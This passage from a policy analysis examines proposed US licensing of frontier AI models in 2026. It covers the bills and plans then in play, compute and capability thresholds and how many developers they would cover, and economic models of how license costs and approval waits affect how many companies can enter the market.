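The government could still stop a model. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the training, release or internal use of any frontier developer's model. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, which is much more favorable to a small company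 with few lawyers than licensing, where the applicant usually has to make its own case.

Trahan had published a revised version by early December, which no longer overrode stronger state laws.

### Blocking powers and waits proposed in fall 2026

In September the Senate majority leader, John Thune, was negotiating another bill with Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and would let the government block the release of certain models, though companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, took these terms from a Reuters report and noted that the negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. The talks had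 stalled by the end of the month, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, wrote that it was unclear whether there would be a bill to introduce before the election.

Cruz blocked a separate bill that would have given an AI Safety Board 45 days' access to models.

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published his own plan in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. It also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This wait would apply to a model's use inside the company, where it may speed up research long before anyone can buy it, whereas most of the federal bills would hold a model back from customers.

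The effect of this wait on the number of frontier developers depends on which model a new one must be "much stronger" than. If the comparison is with the best model in the world, the wait would delay only the leaders, like the yearly growth limit that OpenAI's founders suggested in 2023. At the recent rate of progress, 90 days equals about three and a half points on Epoch AI's scale. If the comparison is with a company's own previous model, the wait would also delay newcomers, perhaps more often than leaders, because a company catching up tends to make larger jumps.

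Amodei did not present his plan as a way to limit the number of companies. He took for granted "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI" and argued that this made the way they built it more important. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reported a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

In the first week of December, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, brought true licensing back to Congress with the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) called it a full licensing regime in *The strongest AI bills yet*, which also discussed the revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members. All three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department organize evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models, but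 only Schiff's would require every covered developer to wait for approval.

### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

| Proposal | Is permission needed? | Stage | Wait | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | Yes, on the natural reading | Development | No deadline | Outline only |
| Center for AI Policy draft, 2024 | Yes, four permits | Hardware, training, weights, release | 60 days for each review | Model text for Congress |
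| Romney group's bill, 2024 | No, but officials may forbid | Release | Reviews of up to 90 days | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | No, but testing is compulsory | Release | No limit on testing | Not passed |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | No, but large developers must register | Training, release and internal use | None, except under emergency orders of 45 or 90 days | Revised, not passed |
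| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft, 2026 | No, but officials may block | Release | Not settled | Talks stalled in September |
| Amodei's plan, 2026 | No, but officials may block | Training and internal use | Perhaps 60 to 90 days | Proposal only |
| MONITOR Act, 2026 | Yes | Release | Until approval | Introduced in December |

None of the eight proposals caps the number of developers, and only three would routinely require a developer to obtain permission. The proposals in the table that came between the Center's April 2024 draft and Schiff's bill relied on testing, registration and powers to intervene. A company that met the testing and registration requirements could usually have proceeded unless an official objected.

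The bills still before Congress will lapse, as the Romney group's did, if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on January 3, 2027. The sponsors could reintroduce them, but most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and in September Roll Call found no AI safety bill with close to enough support. House Speaker Mike Johnson thought the companies could regulate themselves. President Trump dismissed the warnings about AI as a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

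Trump opposes new laws, but developers are still not free to release whatever they like. Hashim and colleagues describe Schiff's license as, in effect, a formal version of what his administration already does.

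## Which developers would need a license

A license can keep a company out only if the company is above the license's threshold or expects to cross it. When Senator Ossoff questioned him in 2023, Altman preferred a threshold based on capability to one based on computing power. According to Hendrix's transcript, he called computing power the "easiest" measure but capability the more accurate one. A computing threshold, he said, would have to go up or down as developers found more efficient methods.

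### Computing power or capability

Computing power is an easy threshold to use because a company can calculate its total before training starts, by multiplying the number of chips by the useful operations each chip performs per second and the length of the run in seconds. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second for 90 days perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, somewhat more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. A company planning such a run would know whether it needed a license, and an inspector could check the company's figure against chip orders or cloud bills.

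Capability is closer to what worries people, but it is harder to turn into a rule. When Ossoff pressed for examples, Altman described a model that can persuade or manipulate people and one that could help create new biological agents. Neither has an obvious cutoff. Officials would have to choose a test and a passing score, and both choices would affect how many companies need a license.

Nobody can test a model before its training begins, so a capability threshold works better for a license to release a model than for a license to train one. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft addressed this by using computing power as the first threshold and adding test scores once training was under way.

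Scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic have recently discussed pretraining loss, a measure somewhere between computing power and capability. It is a model's error in predicting text after the first stage of training. A developer with better methods reaches a lower loss with the same chips, an advantage that a FLOP count does not measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories voluntarily adopt common limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they could monitor their models well enough. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which a model learns to write code and solve science problems, so two models with the same loss could differ in the abilities that a license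 is meant to control.

### The number of companies above a fixed line

Blumenthal and Hawley gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that would need a license. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table uses the announcement dates on Epoch AI's list of models to show how many developers had trained at least one model on that scale by each date. It also shows the count for two round-number compute thresholds that legislators have used.

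| Date | 10²⁵ FLOP | GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| End of 2024 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| Mid-2025 | 12 | 8 | 1 or 2 |
| December 2026 | At least 12 | At least 8 | At least 1 |

When the senators published their framework in September 2023, OpenAI was the only company on Epoch's list with a model at GPT-4's level. Google joined it that December with Gemini Ultra, and Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral, ByteDance and Z.ai followed in 2024. A license requirement set at that level would therefore have gone from covering one company to covering eight within sixteen months. The estimate for Mistral's model is the same as GPT-4's, so a small revision could put it below that level. The numbers for December 2026 are minimums because Epoch's list ends in mid-2025.

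No model crossed the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold until xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025. Epoch guesses that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 followed in May, but thinks its training compute could be anywhere from half to twice the threshold.

In 2025, forecasters expected the number of models above each training-compute threshold to rise steeply. Epoch AI projected around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028.

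These are counts of models. The number of developers grows more slowly because the leading companies each train several models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the 33 models on Epoch's list. If developers continued to average just under three models each, 30 models would mean about eleven developers and 200 would mean about seventy. This is a rough estimate, but seventy is far more than the handful legislators had in mind.

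The projection for 10²⁶ FLOP may already be too high. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish announced on December 4 that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less training compute than that. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that McCandlish's figure includes the later stages of training. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov guessed that the largest models, such as Claude Fable, were still above the threshold.

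McCandlish also thinks outsiders have generally overestimated how much computing power Anthropic uses. This makes Epoch's guess about Claude Opus 4 less likely to be right, and xAI may have been the only developer above 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025. Anthropic believes other companies need more computing power than it does to get the same results, and it may be right. Still, a license requirement starting at 10²⁶ FLOP would have missed most of that year's models from Anthropic, a leading developer.

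### Fixed lines and moving lines

Cheaper chips bring more companies above any fixed licensing threshold each year. If the threshold is based on capability, better methods also bring more companies above it, because developers can get the same performance for less money. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a set of answers that cost $1,000 would cost $77 a year later and less than 50 cents after three years.

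That rate varies a good deal with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell about 24-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only about threefold on another. All these figures are for running a model, not training one. But a model is often cheaper to run because it is smaller, and a smaller model takes less computing power to train on the same amount of text. Training costs for a given score will probably fall too, though perhaps not as quickly.

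If the computing power needed to match GPT-4 fell by only a factor of three each year, a developer could match it three years later with about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. That developer would be far below a threshold set at GPT-4's computing power but would need a license under one set at GPT-4's capability. The two thresholds would have covered the same company in 2023, but they would now cover very different groups. All ten developers in Epoch's September 2026 ranking scored at least as high as GPT-5, so the capability threshold would cover all of them and others further behind.

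A licensing requirement could also apply to people who have never trained a large model. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. If Congress set a fixed capability threshold at the level of today's best model, hobbyists could probably be running models above it by the end of next year. A company that downloaded and adapted such a model might need a license, unless the law covered only the original developer.

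A threshold that moves with the best models avoids this growth. One such rule would require a license for any model trained with at least a tenth as much computing power as the largest so far. Epoch estimates that Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so the threshold after its release would have been 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In mid-2025, only xAI, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta had models above that, and Meta's only one was still in training. The same five companies were the American frontier developers in September 2026. The threshold would have missed the three Chinese ones, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

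A moving capability line could include them. If developers within seven months of the leader had needed a license in September, the requirement would by definition have covered only the eight frontier developers. Companies could not be sure a year ahead where the line would be, but they would know it was unlikely to fall. At worst, a company planning a model would usually apply for a license it turned out not to need.

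A moving threshold, however, would help newcomers no more than Altman's exemption for small companies, because a newcomer would still need a license once it reached the frontier. The threshold determines how many companies have to apply, but licensing could still have a large effect on the number of frontier developers even if few have to apply.

Tests based on company size can exempt newcomers for longer. Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, published a proposal to regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful models, rather than particular models, because descriptions of models quickly go out of date. A revenue test, such as the FRONTIER Act's, likewise exempts a newcomer until it has an income. But that exemption leaves the public with no protection from a dangerous model made by a small developer.

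### Thresholds now in law

Legislators in Europe and three American states have already had to choose thresholds, though for milder rules than a license.

| Law | Model threshold | Revenue test for the main duties | Developers above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | At least 12 |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million a year | A handful |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Same as California | Same as California |
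| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Same as California | Same as California |

The state laws are so similar because New York and Illinois adopted California's definitions. Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) reports that New York's law at first covered only models that cost over $100 million to train and models distilled from them, and that the state dropped both provisions in March 2026. California's revenue threshold was also $100 million originally. Legislators raised it to $500 million to address objections to the bill, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

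Most developers keep their total training compute secret, so outsiders can't tell exactly how many of them the state laws cover. Brookings puts the number at "only a handful of actors", and Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples. All three have far more than $500 million in revenue, so whether the laws cover companies like these depends on the FLOP threshold. McCandlish complained that, because of this threshold, the rules had already failed to cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

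Europe's count of twelve is also uncertain. A company above 10²⁵ FLOP can escape the stricter rules by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Nvidia and Mistral, which are far behind the leader, would have a good case. Third Way points out that European officials can also designate a model below the threshold based on its capabilities, which would let them add efficient developers such as DeepSeek. The European Commission can also change the threshold. California legislators struck out a similar power for the attorney general, and the state's law requires only a yearly reassessment.

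A developer that meets its duties under the four laws can release a model without official approval, so the laws offer little evidence about how many developers a license would keep out. The state laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In California, according to the law firm ZwillGen, even a small frontier developer has to publish a report with each new frontier model, while some other duties apply only above the revenue line. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028 (Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* gives the date), but Fortune (2026) reported that the auditor only reviews whether a company follows its own policies. The European law requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks.

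California may go further. In November 2026 the Governor of California announced recommendations for mandatory safety standards, independent testing throughout development and a state power to shut down models in an emergency (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The standards would apply to "all AI companies". Taken literally, that would replace a threshold that covers a handful of companies with a rule that covers thousands, although the state has not proposed requiring them all to get a license.

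The most heated argument about thresholds is now over 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic supported 10²⁶ as a starting point for California's law, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. In October, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked a draft federal bill that used the 10²⁵ threshold and that he attributed to Anthropic. He wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

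The forecasts support Sacks on the number of models, since well over a hundred could exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Whether their developers would have to comply depends on how the bill defines a large developer. With a revenue test like California's, most startups would stay exempt however many FLOP they used. McCandlish argues that the lower threshold would affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because Anthropic's models need less computing power and more of them fall between the two thresholds. That is plausible for companies already at the frontier, but it does not address Sacks's worry about companies that have yet to grow.

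### Staying below the line

A company could avoid needing a license by staying just below the threshold. Brookings reports a worry that California's law encourages this, either by keeping a training run below 10²⁶ FLOP or by structuring the business to keep revenue under $500 million. A license requirement would give companies a much stronger reason to stay below the threshold than present laws do, since those mostly require them to publish documents.

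There is little evidence that any developer has kept its models below a compute threshold to avoid regulation. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below 10²⁶ FLOP, but the company disclosed this itself and asked for a lower threshold, which suggests it was not trying to avoid the law. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

Epoch's list also cannot show whether developers are keeping models just below the European threshold. Six of its models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the threshold, but the list leaves out models that stopped below it. Epoch's estimates are not precise enough to show which models stopped just short, so an agency would need the companies' own records to catch developers doing this.

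The definition of a training run can close part of the gap. California counts later fine-tuning and other modifications toward the total, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by stopping at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and training the model further later. It can still wait for better methods. If the computing power needed for a given result falls threefold in a year, a company that stays below a fixed threshold can match a model trained with three times that much computing power about a year later. By then it would usually be too far behind to count as a frontier developer. McCandlish's figures suggest that a company with unusually good methods might not fall behind at all.

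### Distilling a larger model

Distillation can give a developer much of a large model's ability without repeating its training. The developer has the large model answer many questions, then trains a smaller model to imitate the answers. Training the smaller model may take a tiny fraction of the computing power, which would put it below the licensing threshold unless the law also counts the large model's training.

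Developers do distill large models into smaller ones. In January 2025 DeepSeek published six small models, which it made by training Alibaba and Meta models on the output of its much larger R1. But distillation is useful because it makes models cheaper to run, so its popularity does not show that anyone is avoiding regulation. Not every efficient model is distilled. Amodei said that Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet without using any larger or more expensive model.

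A company that distills its own large model would already have needed a license for that model. But a licensing law can miss a company that copies another developer's model, either by training on answers it pays for or by downloading the weights. New York's original bill would have covered some of these copies, but the amended law has no such provision. If a licensing law had the same gap, a company could stay a few months behind the leaders without ever applying for a license, as long as the leaders kept releasing models it could learn from. The license would then do more to separate the developers that train the largest models from those that follow them than to reduce the number of frontier developers.

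## How license costs affect entry

A company above the threshold has to work out whether a frontier model would still be profitable after the cost of a license. Economists have a standard model of such decisions, which they can use to calculate how expensive a license must be before a company stays out.

### The free-entry model

Companies in the model decide in two steps. Each first chooses whether to enter, which means paying a fixed cost of entry, F, that stays the same however much it later sells. The companies that entered then compete for customers. *Static Models of Oligopoly*, a set of university lecture notes, derives what each of them earns:

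1. The price falls in a straight line as the companies sell more: p = 1 − X/S, where X is total sales and S is the size of the market.
2. Each company increases its sales until one more unit would bring in no more than it loses through the lower price on all the others. With n identical companies and no running costs, each sells S/(n+1) units at a price of 1/(n+1).
3. Multiplying the two gives each company's earnings before fixed costs, S/(n+1)².

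S is not the same as revenue. A company with the market to itself would earn S/4, while five companies would earn S/36 each, or about S/7 in total. Each entrant takes customers from the others and lowers the price for everyone.

Companies keep entering as long as the next one can cover its fixed cost. The last to manage it is the marginal entrant. *Cournot Industry Performance*, a textbook chapter, gives the stopping rule: n companies can cover their fixed costs, but n + 1 could not. If a license adds a cost L to F, then, ignoring fractions of a company,

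n + 1 = √(S / (F + L)).

Because of the square root, the number of companies changes only modestly when fixed costs change. Even if fixed costs doubled, a market with eight companies would still have room for five or six.

### Two markets with five companies

The two markets below differ fortyfold in size, but S is 37.5 times F in both, so each has room for five companies.

| | Large market | Small market |
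|---|---|---|
| Market size, S | $150 billion | $3.75 billion |
| Fixed cost of entry, F | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Earnings of each of five companies before fixed costs | $4.167 billion | $104.2 million |
| License cost that would remove one company | Over $167 million | Over $4.2 million |
| Companies left after a $20 million license | Five | Four |

The effect of a license on entry depends on its cost relative to a company's other costs. In the large market, a $20 million license adds half a percent to fixed costs and does not change the number of companies. In the small market, it adds 20%, and the fifth company can no longer cover its costs.

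The fifth company in both examples is also close to breaking even. If S in the large market were $190 billion instead of $150 billion, there would still be only five companies, but each would earn about $5.28 billion before fixed costs. A license would then have to cost nearly $1.3 billion to remove one.

There were eight frontier developers in September 2026. With eight equal companies, the license cost needed to remove one could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 23% of a company's fixed costs. Nobody outside the companies knows where in that range the industry is. If every point in the range is equally likely, a license that adds 1% to fixed costs has about a 4% chance of removing a company, and one that adds 10% has about a 43% chance.

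### What frontier developers spend

The cost of the largest training run is a poor guide to F. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of such runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027, which only the best-funded organizations could afford. Growth has been somewhat slower since. *The price of the frontier* (Poleg), which charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, puts the most expensive run at hundreds of millions of dollars. That is roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, or about a doubling each year.

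Most spending on research computing goes to experiments and other research rather than to the final training runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and only a tenth of that on final runs. They found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that had just published their accounts. Z.ai spent about 12% of its research computing budget on final runs, and MiniMax about 23%.

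A company behind the frontier can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip many of their failed experiments, so its F should be lower. It should also spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a firm conclusion.

Epoch AI has broken down three companies' spending. The last row of the table supposes that a license costs $100 million a year.

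| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing | $4.1 billion | $142 million | $183 million |
| Staff | $2.9 billion | $48 million | $72 million |
| Both, at a yearly rate | $7.0 billion | $253 million | $510 million |
| License cost as a share of both | 1.4% | 39% | 20% |

Anthropic's situation thus resembles the large market in the earlier example, and MiniMax's resembles the small one. Neither MiniMax nor Z.ai was among the eight frontier developers in September, but Z.ai was only nine months behind the leader. A license would matter most to companies like Z.ai, which have some prospect of reaching the frontier but little money to spare.

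Anthropic's costs have grown since. It spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to *R&D World*. In the same magazine's *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*, Buntz (2026) quoted the company's president, Daniela Amodei, on the "really big upfront cost" of AI. At the first-half rate, a $100 million license would add only about half a percent to Anthropic's annual research and development spending.

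F also depends on whether a company buys its computers or rents them. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Epoch AI estimates that this comes to about $8.5 billion a year over the life of the equipment, or $13 billion a year if the servers last only three years. A newcomer that rents avoids the initial $38 billion but has to pay the owner's profit margin and may have to sign a long contract. A company that needs less than a gigawatt can start with less money.

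### What compliance might cost

Most published estimates of compliance costs concern ordinary AI products, not frontier models. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the EU's AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, and could add up to 17% to development costs. An expense of €400,000 would be negligible for OpenAI, but 17% of its 2024 research computing budget would be $850 million. The two estimates match only for a project costing about €2.4 million, so it makes little sense to apply the percentage to a frontier developer.

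American estimates have the same limitation. In *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, Rinehart (2025) estimated that a bill on automated decisions would cost a company $2 million to $6 million over ten years. Rinehart opposed the bill and got the numbers by asking four language models, so they are weak evidence even for that bill. According to AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, the state of California estimated that a rule requiring privacy risk assessments would cost all affected businesses together $89 million to $354 million in the first year, and only 15–30% as much in later years. The state assumed a wage of $100.61 an hour for lawyers. At that wage, the $20 million cost of the license in the small-market example would pay for about a hundred lawyers working full time for a year.

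Under most of the proposals, a developer seeking a frontier license would have to test its models for dangerous abilities, secure their weights and pay for outside audits, in addition to hiring lawyers. The $100 million in the table would cover a hundred specialists at $1 million each, including the computers they use. That figure is a guess. It is probably more than paperwork and testing would cost, but it could be far too low if the agency required security that can keep out a foreign intelligence service.

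Leading companies already do much of this work, so a license would add less to their costs than to a newcomer's. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) describes California's revenue test. A similar test would keep the license cost L small for a startup until it had customers, so the license would hardly affect its decision to enter.

### The cost of waiting

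Delay could cost a developer much more than compliance. Suppose customers buy a model for T days before something better replaces it. If the developer waits d days for approval and the replacement still arrives on the original date, the developer loses about d/T of the model's revenue. The table shows the loss for a model that would have brought in $1 billion, and how many companies would remain if every company in the large market lost the same share of revenue.

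| Wait | Loss if the model sells for 180 days | Companies left | Loss if it sells for 365 days | Companies left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Five | None | Five |
| 30 days | $167 million | Four | $82 million | Four |
| 60 days | $333 million | Four, just breaking even | $164 million | Four |
| 90 days | $500 million | Three | $247 million | Four |

In the large market, a company could pay eight times the $20 million license cost and still stay, but a 30-day wait would drive it out. If the sales life were one year, a 15-day wait would drive it out.

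The sums are larger for the leading developers. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. If a new model would raise revenue by a tenth, waiting 30 days for approval would cost the company $550 million in sales, and waiting 90 days would cost $1.7 billion. The lost profit would be smaller, because the company would save the expense of serving those customers.

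Even 180 days may overstate a flagship model's sales life, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its successor in the same fall. A model also tends to earn most while it is new, so the first weeks of sales are the worst to lose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to customers' dislike of three of its Opus models while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45% in three months, so a company that falls behind does not lose all its business at once.

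A delay costs a company less if every developer has to wait, because each model's replacement is also late and the model is on sale for as many days as before. The company loses only the use of the money in the meantime. At 10% interest, postponing the fifth company's $4.17 billion by 30 to 90 days would cost between $34 million and $103 million. That is less than the $167 million it has to spare, so all five companies would remain. The same 90 days can therefore remove a company or leave the number unchanged, depending on whether its competitors also wait. They might not if they were abroad, below the threshold or quicker to get approval.

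A newcomer is worse off even under equal waits, because it has no earlier model to sell in the meantime. The waits of 60 to 90 days in recent federal proposals are long enough for this to matter. A newcomer spending at MiniMax's 2025 rate of about $700,000 a day on research computing and staff would need another $63 million to fund a 90-day review. Not all of that money would be wasted, because the newcomer could work on its next model during the review, but it would have to raise the money before investors knew whether the first model would be approved or sell.

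### Raising rivals' costs

An established company can profit from a license even if it pays the same price as every other company. In the large market, a $100 million license would remove nobody and reduce each company's profit by $100 million. A $200 million license would remove one company, and the remaining four would each earn $6 billion before fixed costs. After fixed costs and the license, each would make $1.8 billion, compared with $167 million before there was a license. A company would favor the $200 million license if it was sure that a different company would leave.

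Salop and Scheffman (1983) developed the general theory in *Raising Rivals' Costs*. A company that cuts prices to drive out competitors loses money at once and can only hope to recover it later. If it raises their costs instead, they sell less or charge more, and it gains immediately even if none of them leaves the market. It also doesn't need large financial reserves. Salop and Scheffman mention product standards and other regulations as possible means, and point out that a mandatory standard may exclude rivals while being "virtually costless" to the dominant company.

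"Raising Rivals' Costs" (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) gives the example of an industry-wide wage agreement, which raised costs more for small, labor-intensive companies than for large ones that relied on machinery. A rule that every developer must employ the same number of safety specialists would have a similar effect. In the paper's model, a dominant company profits from raising its rivals' costs if the price it can charge for its existing output rises by more than its own average cost.

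That condition concerns rivals' marginal costs, meaning the cost of serving one more customer. A license is mostly a fixed cost, and a rival that has paid for it has no reason to charge more. Hviid and Olczak's *Raising rivals' fixed costs* notes that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs, and examines fixed costs instead. In the simple entry model, a higher fixed cost helps the established companies only if it makes another company leave the market or stay out of it.

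An incumbent's willingness to pay for a license does not prove that the license is harmless to competition, though we can't infer from this why a particular company asked for a license.

### Spending races

The examples so far treat F as given, but frontier developers choose how much to spend, and much of F comes from their attempts to outspend each other. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton called this kind of spending an endogenous sunk cost. It is sunk because a company can't get the money back if it leaves the market, and endogenous because competition determines the amount.

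A larger market normally has room for more companies. If S in the large market doubled to $300 billion while F stayed at $4 billion, seven companies could enter instead of five. But a larger market also makes having the best product more valuable, so each company has reason to spend more on research. If F doubled too, only five could enter. Sutton showed that the number of companies in such industries can stay small however large the market becomes, even without a regulator.

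Frontier AI looks much like this. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. The companies have also made spending commitments far ahead. Rubio-Licht reports that Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, about half of it before the end of 2030. Anthropic's quarterly revenue has recently grown even faster than its computing costs, twelvefold in a year. That growth by itself would leave room for more entrants, but the spending commitments suggest that costs will catch up.

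A race also makes a fixed license cost less important over time. When S and F both double in the large market, the license cost needed to remove a company doubles from $167 million to $333 million. A $200 million license, which would have removed one company before the doubling, would then remove none. The license cost would not become less important in this way if the agency demanded more testing and security as models improved, because L would then rise with F.

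If a license kept a company out of the market, the economy as a whole would not necessarily be worse off. A new company takes some of its sales from existing companies and duplicates their fixed costs. In one example in *Static Models of Oligopoly*, seven companies enter when entry is free, but total benefit after costs would be largest with three. The example assumes that the companies sell identical products, and it leaves out the value of new ideas and of spreading power among more companies.

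### A license that attracts customers

A license could also increase the size of the market, S, because a hospital or bank that cannot judge whether a model is safe might buy one that an agency has approved. If a $200 million license made the large market 0.8% larger, all five companies could stay. In the small market, S would have to grow by 15% to offset the $20 million license.

A license would probably help an unknown company most, because its customers and investors have little else to judge it by. OpenAI and Anthropic already have reputations and money. Mowshowitz calculates from Anthropic's filing that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, so a license could do little to improve its access to capital.

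There is little sign that doubts about safety hold back most business customers. Buntz reports that Uber used up a year's AI budget in four months and then limited spending to $1,500 per employee per month, and that Walmart introduced similar caps. Companies like these already trust the models enough to run up large bills. If a license made AI more expensive, developers might lose more business from them than they gained from cautious customers such as hospitals.

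### Unequal companies

The assumption that all companies are equal is the least realistic part of the model. Small differences in running costs can produce large differences in profit. Suppose two companies share a market and earn equal profits, each with running costs equal to 20% of the highest price anyone would pay. If one reduces its costs to 10% while the other's rise to 30%, the formula in *Static Models of Oligopoly* gives the first company almost five times the profit of the second. A license that cost the second company all of its profit would then cost the first only about a fifth of its own.

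Frontier developers differ widely in revenue. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, although three Chinese developers were within seven months of the lead in September. Their low revenue makes the Chinese companies vulnerable to a high fixed license cost. But they also spend much less, so revenue alone doesn't show which company is closest to leaving the market.

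Some developers don't need their models to make a profit. Google, Meta, Alibaba and Amazon have other businesses that can pay for AI research and benefit from it, so they could keep training frontier models long after an independent company with the same AI revenue had given up. A company deterred by the cost of a license is therefore more likely to be independent, and a costly license would tend to leave frontier AI to large technology groups.

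These groups also control much of what their competitors need. Anthropic rents most of its computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also its investors, customers and rivals. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company warned investors that these suppliers could put their own needs first. A newcomer with less bargaining power might face a higher F than these suppliers do for the same chips.

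The model also treats entering and staying as the same decision. A company that has already built its data centers and trained its staff will continue as long as its revenue covers the costs it could still avoid, while a newcomer will enter only if it expects to recover all its costs. A new license would therefore usually deter entrants before it drove out existing companies. The difference is smaller in frontier AI than in an industry such as railways, because a developer that stops spending falls behind within months. A developer can also rent out computers that its own models do not need. Forlini reports that SpaceX, the parent of xAI, has agreed to provide xAI's rival Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion in computing through 2029.

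## Measured effects of entry rules in other industries

Apart from China's approval system, no licensing of frontier AI has lasted long enough for economists to measure its effect on entry. They have measured the effects of standards in other industries, including three that anyone who meets the standard may enter. Europe's data protection law sets standards but requires no permission. US regulators approve each medical device separately, much as they would if they licensed each AI model. Occupational licenses go to people, which is closer to licensing an AI company.

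### Europe's data protection law

The European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016 and began enforcing it on May 25, 2018. Companies need a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal data, and they must secure the data and document their compliance. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide revenue. The law doesn't require companies to get approval before opening, so it can discourage entry only through compliance costs, lower income from data and the fear of fines.

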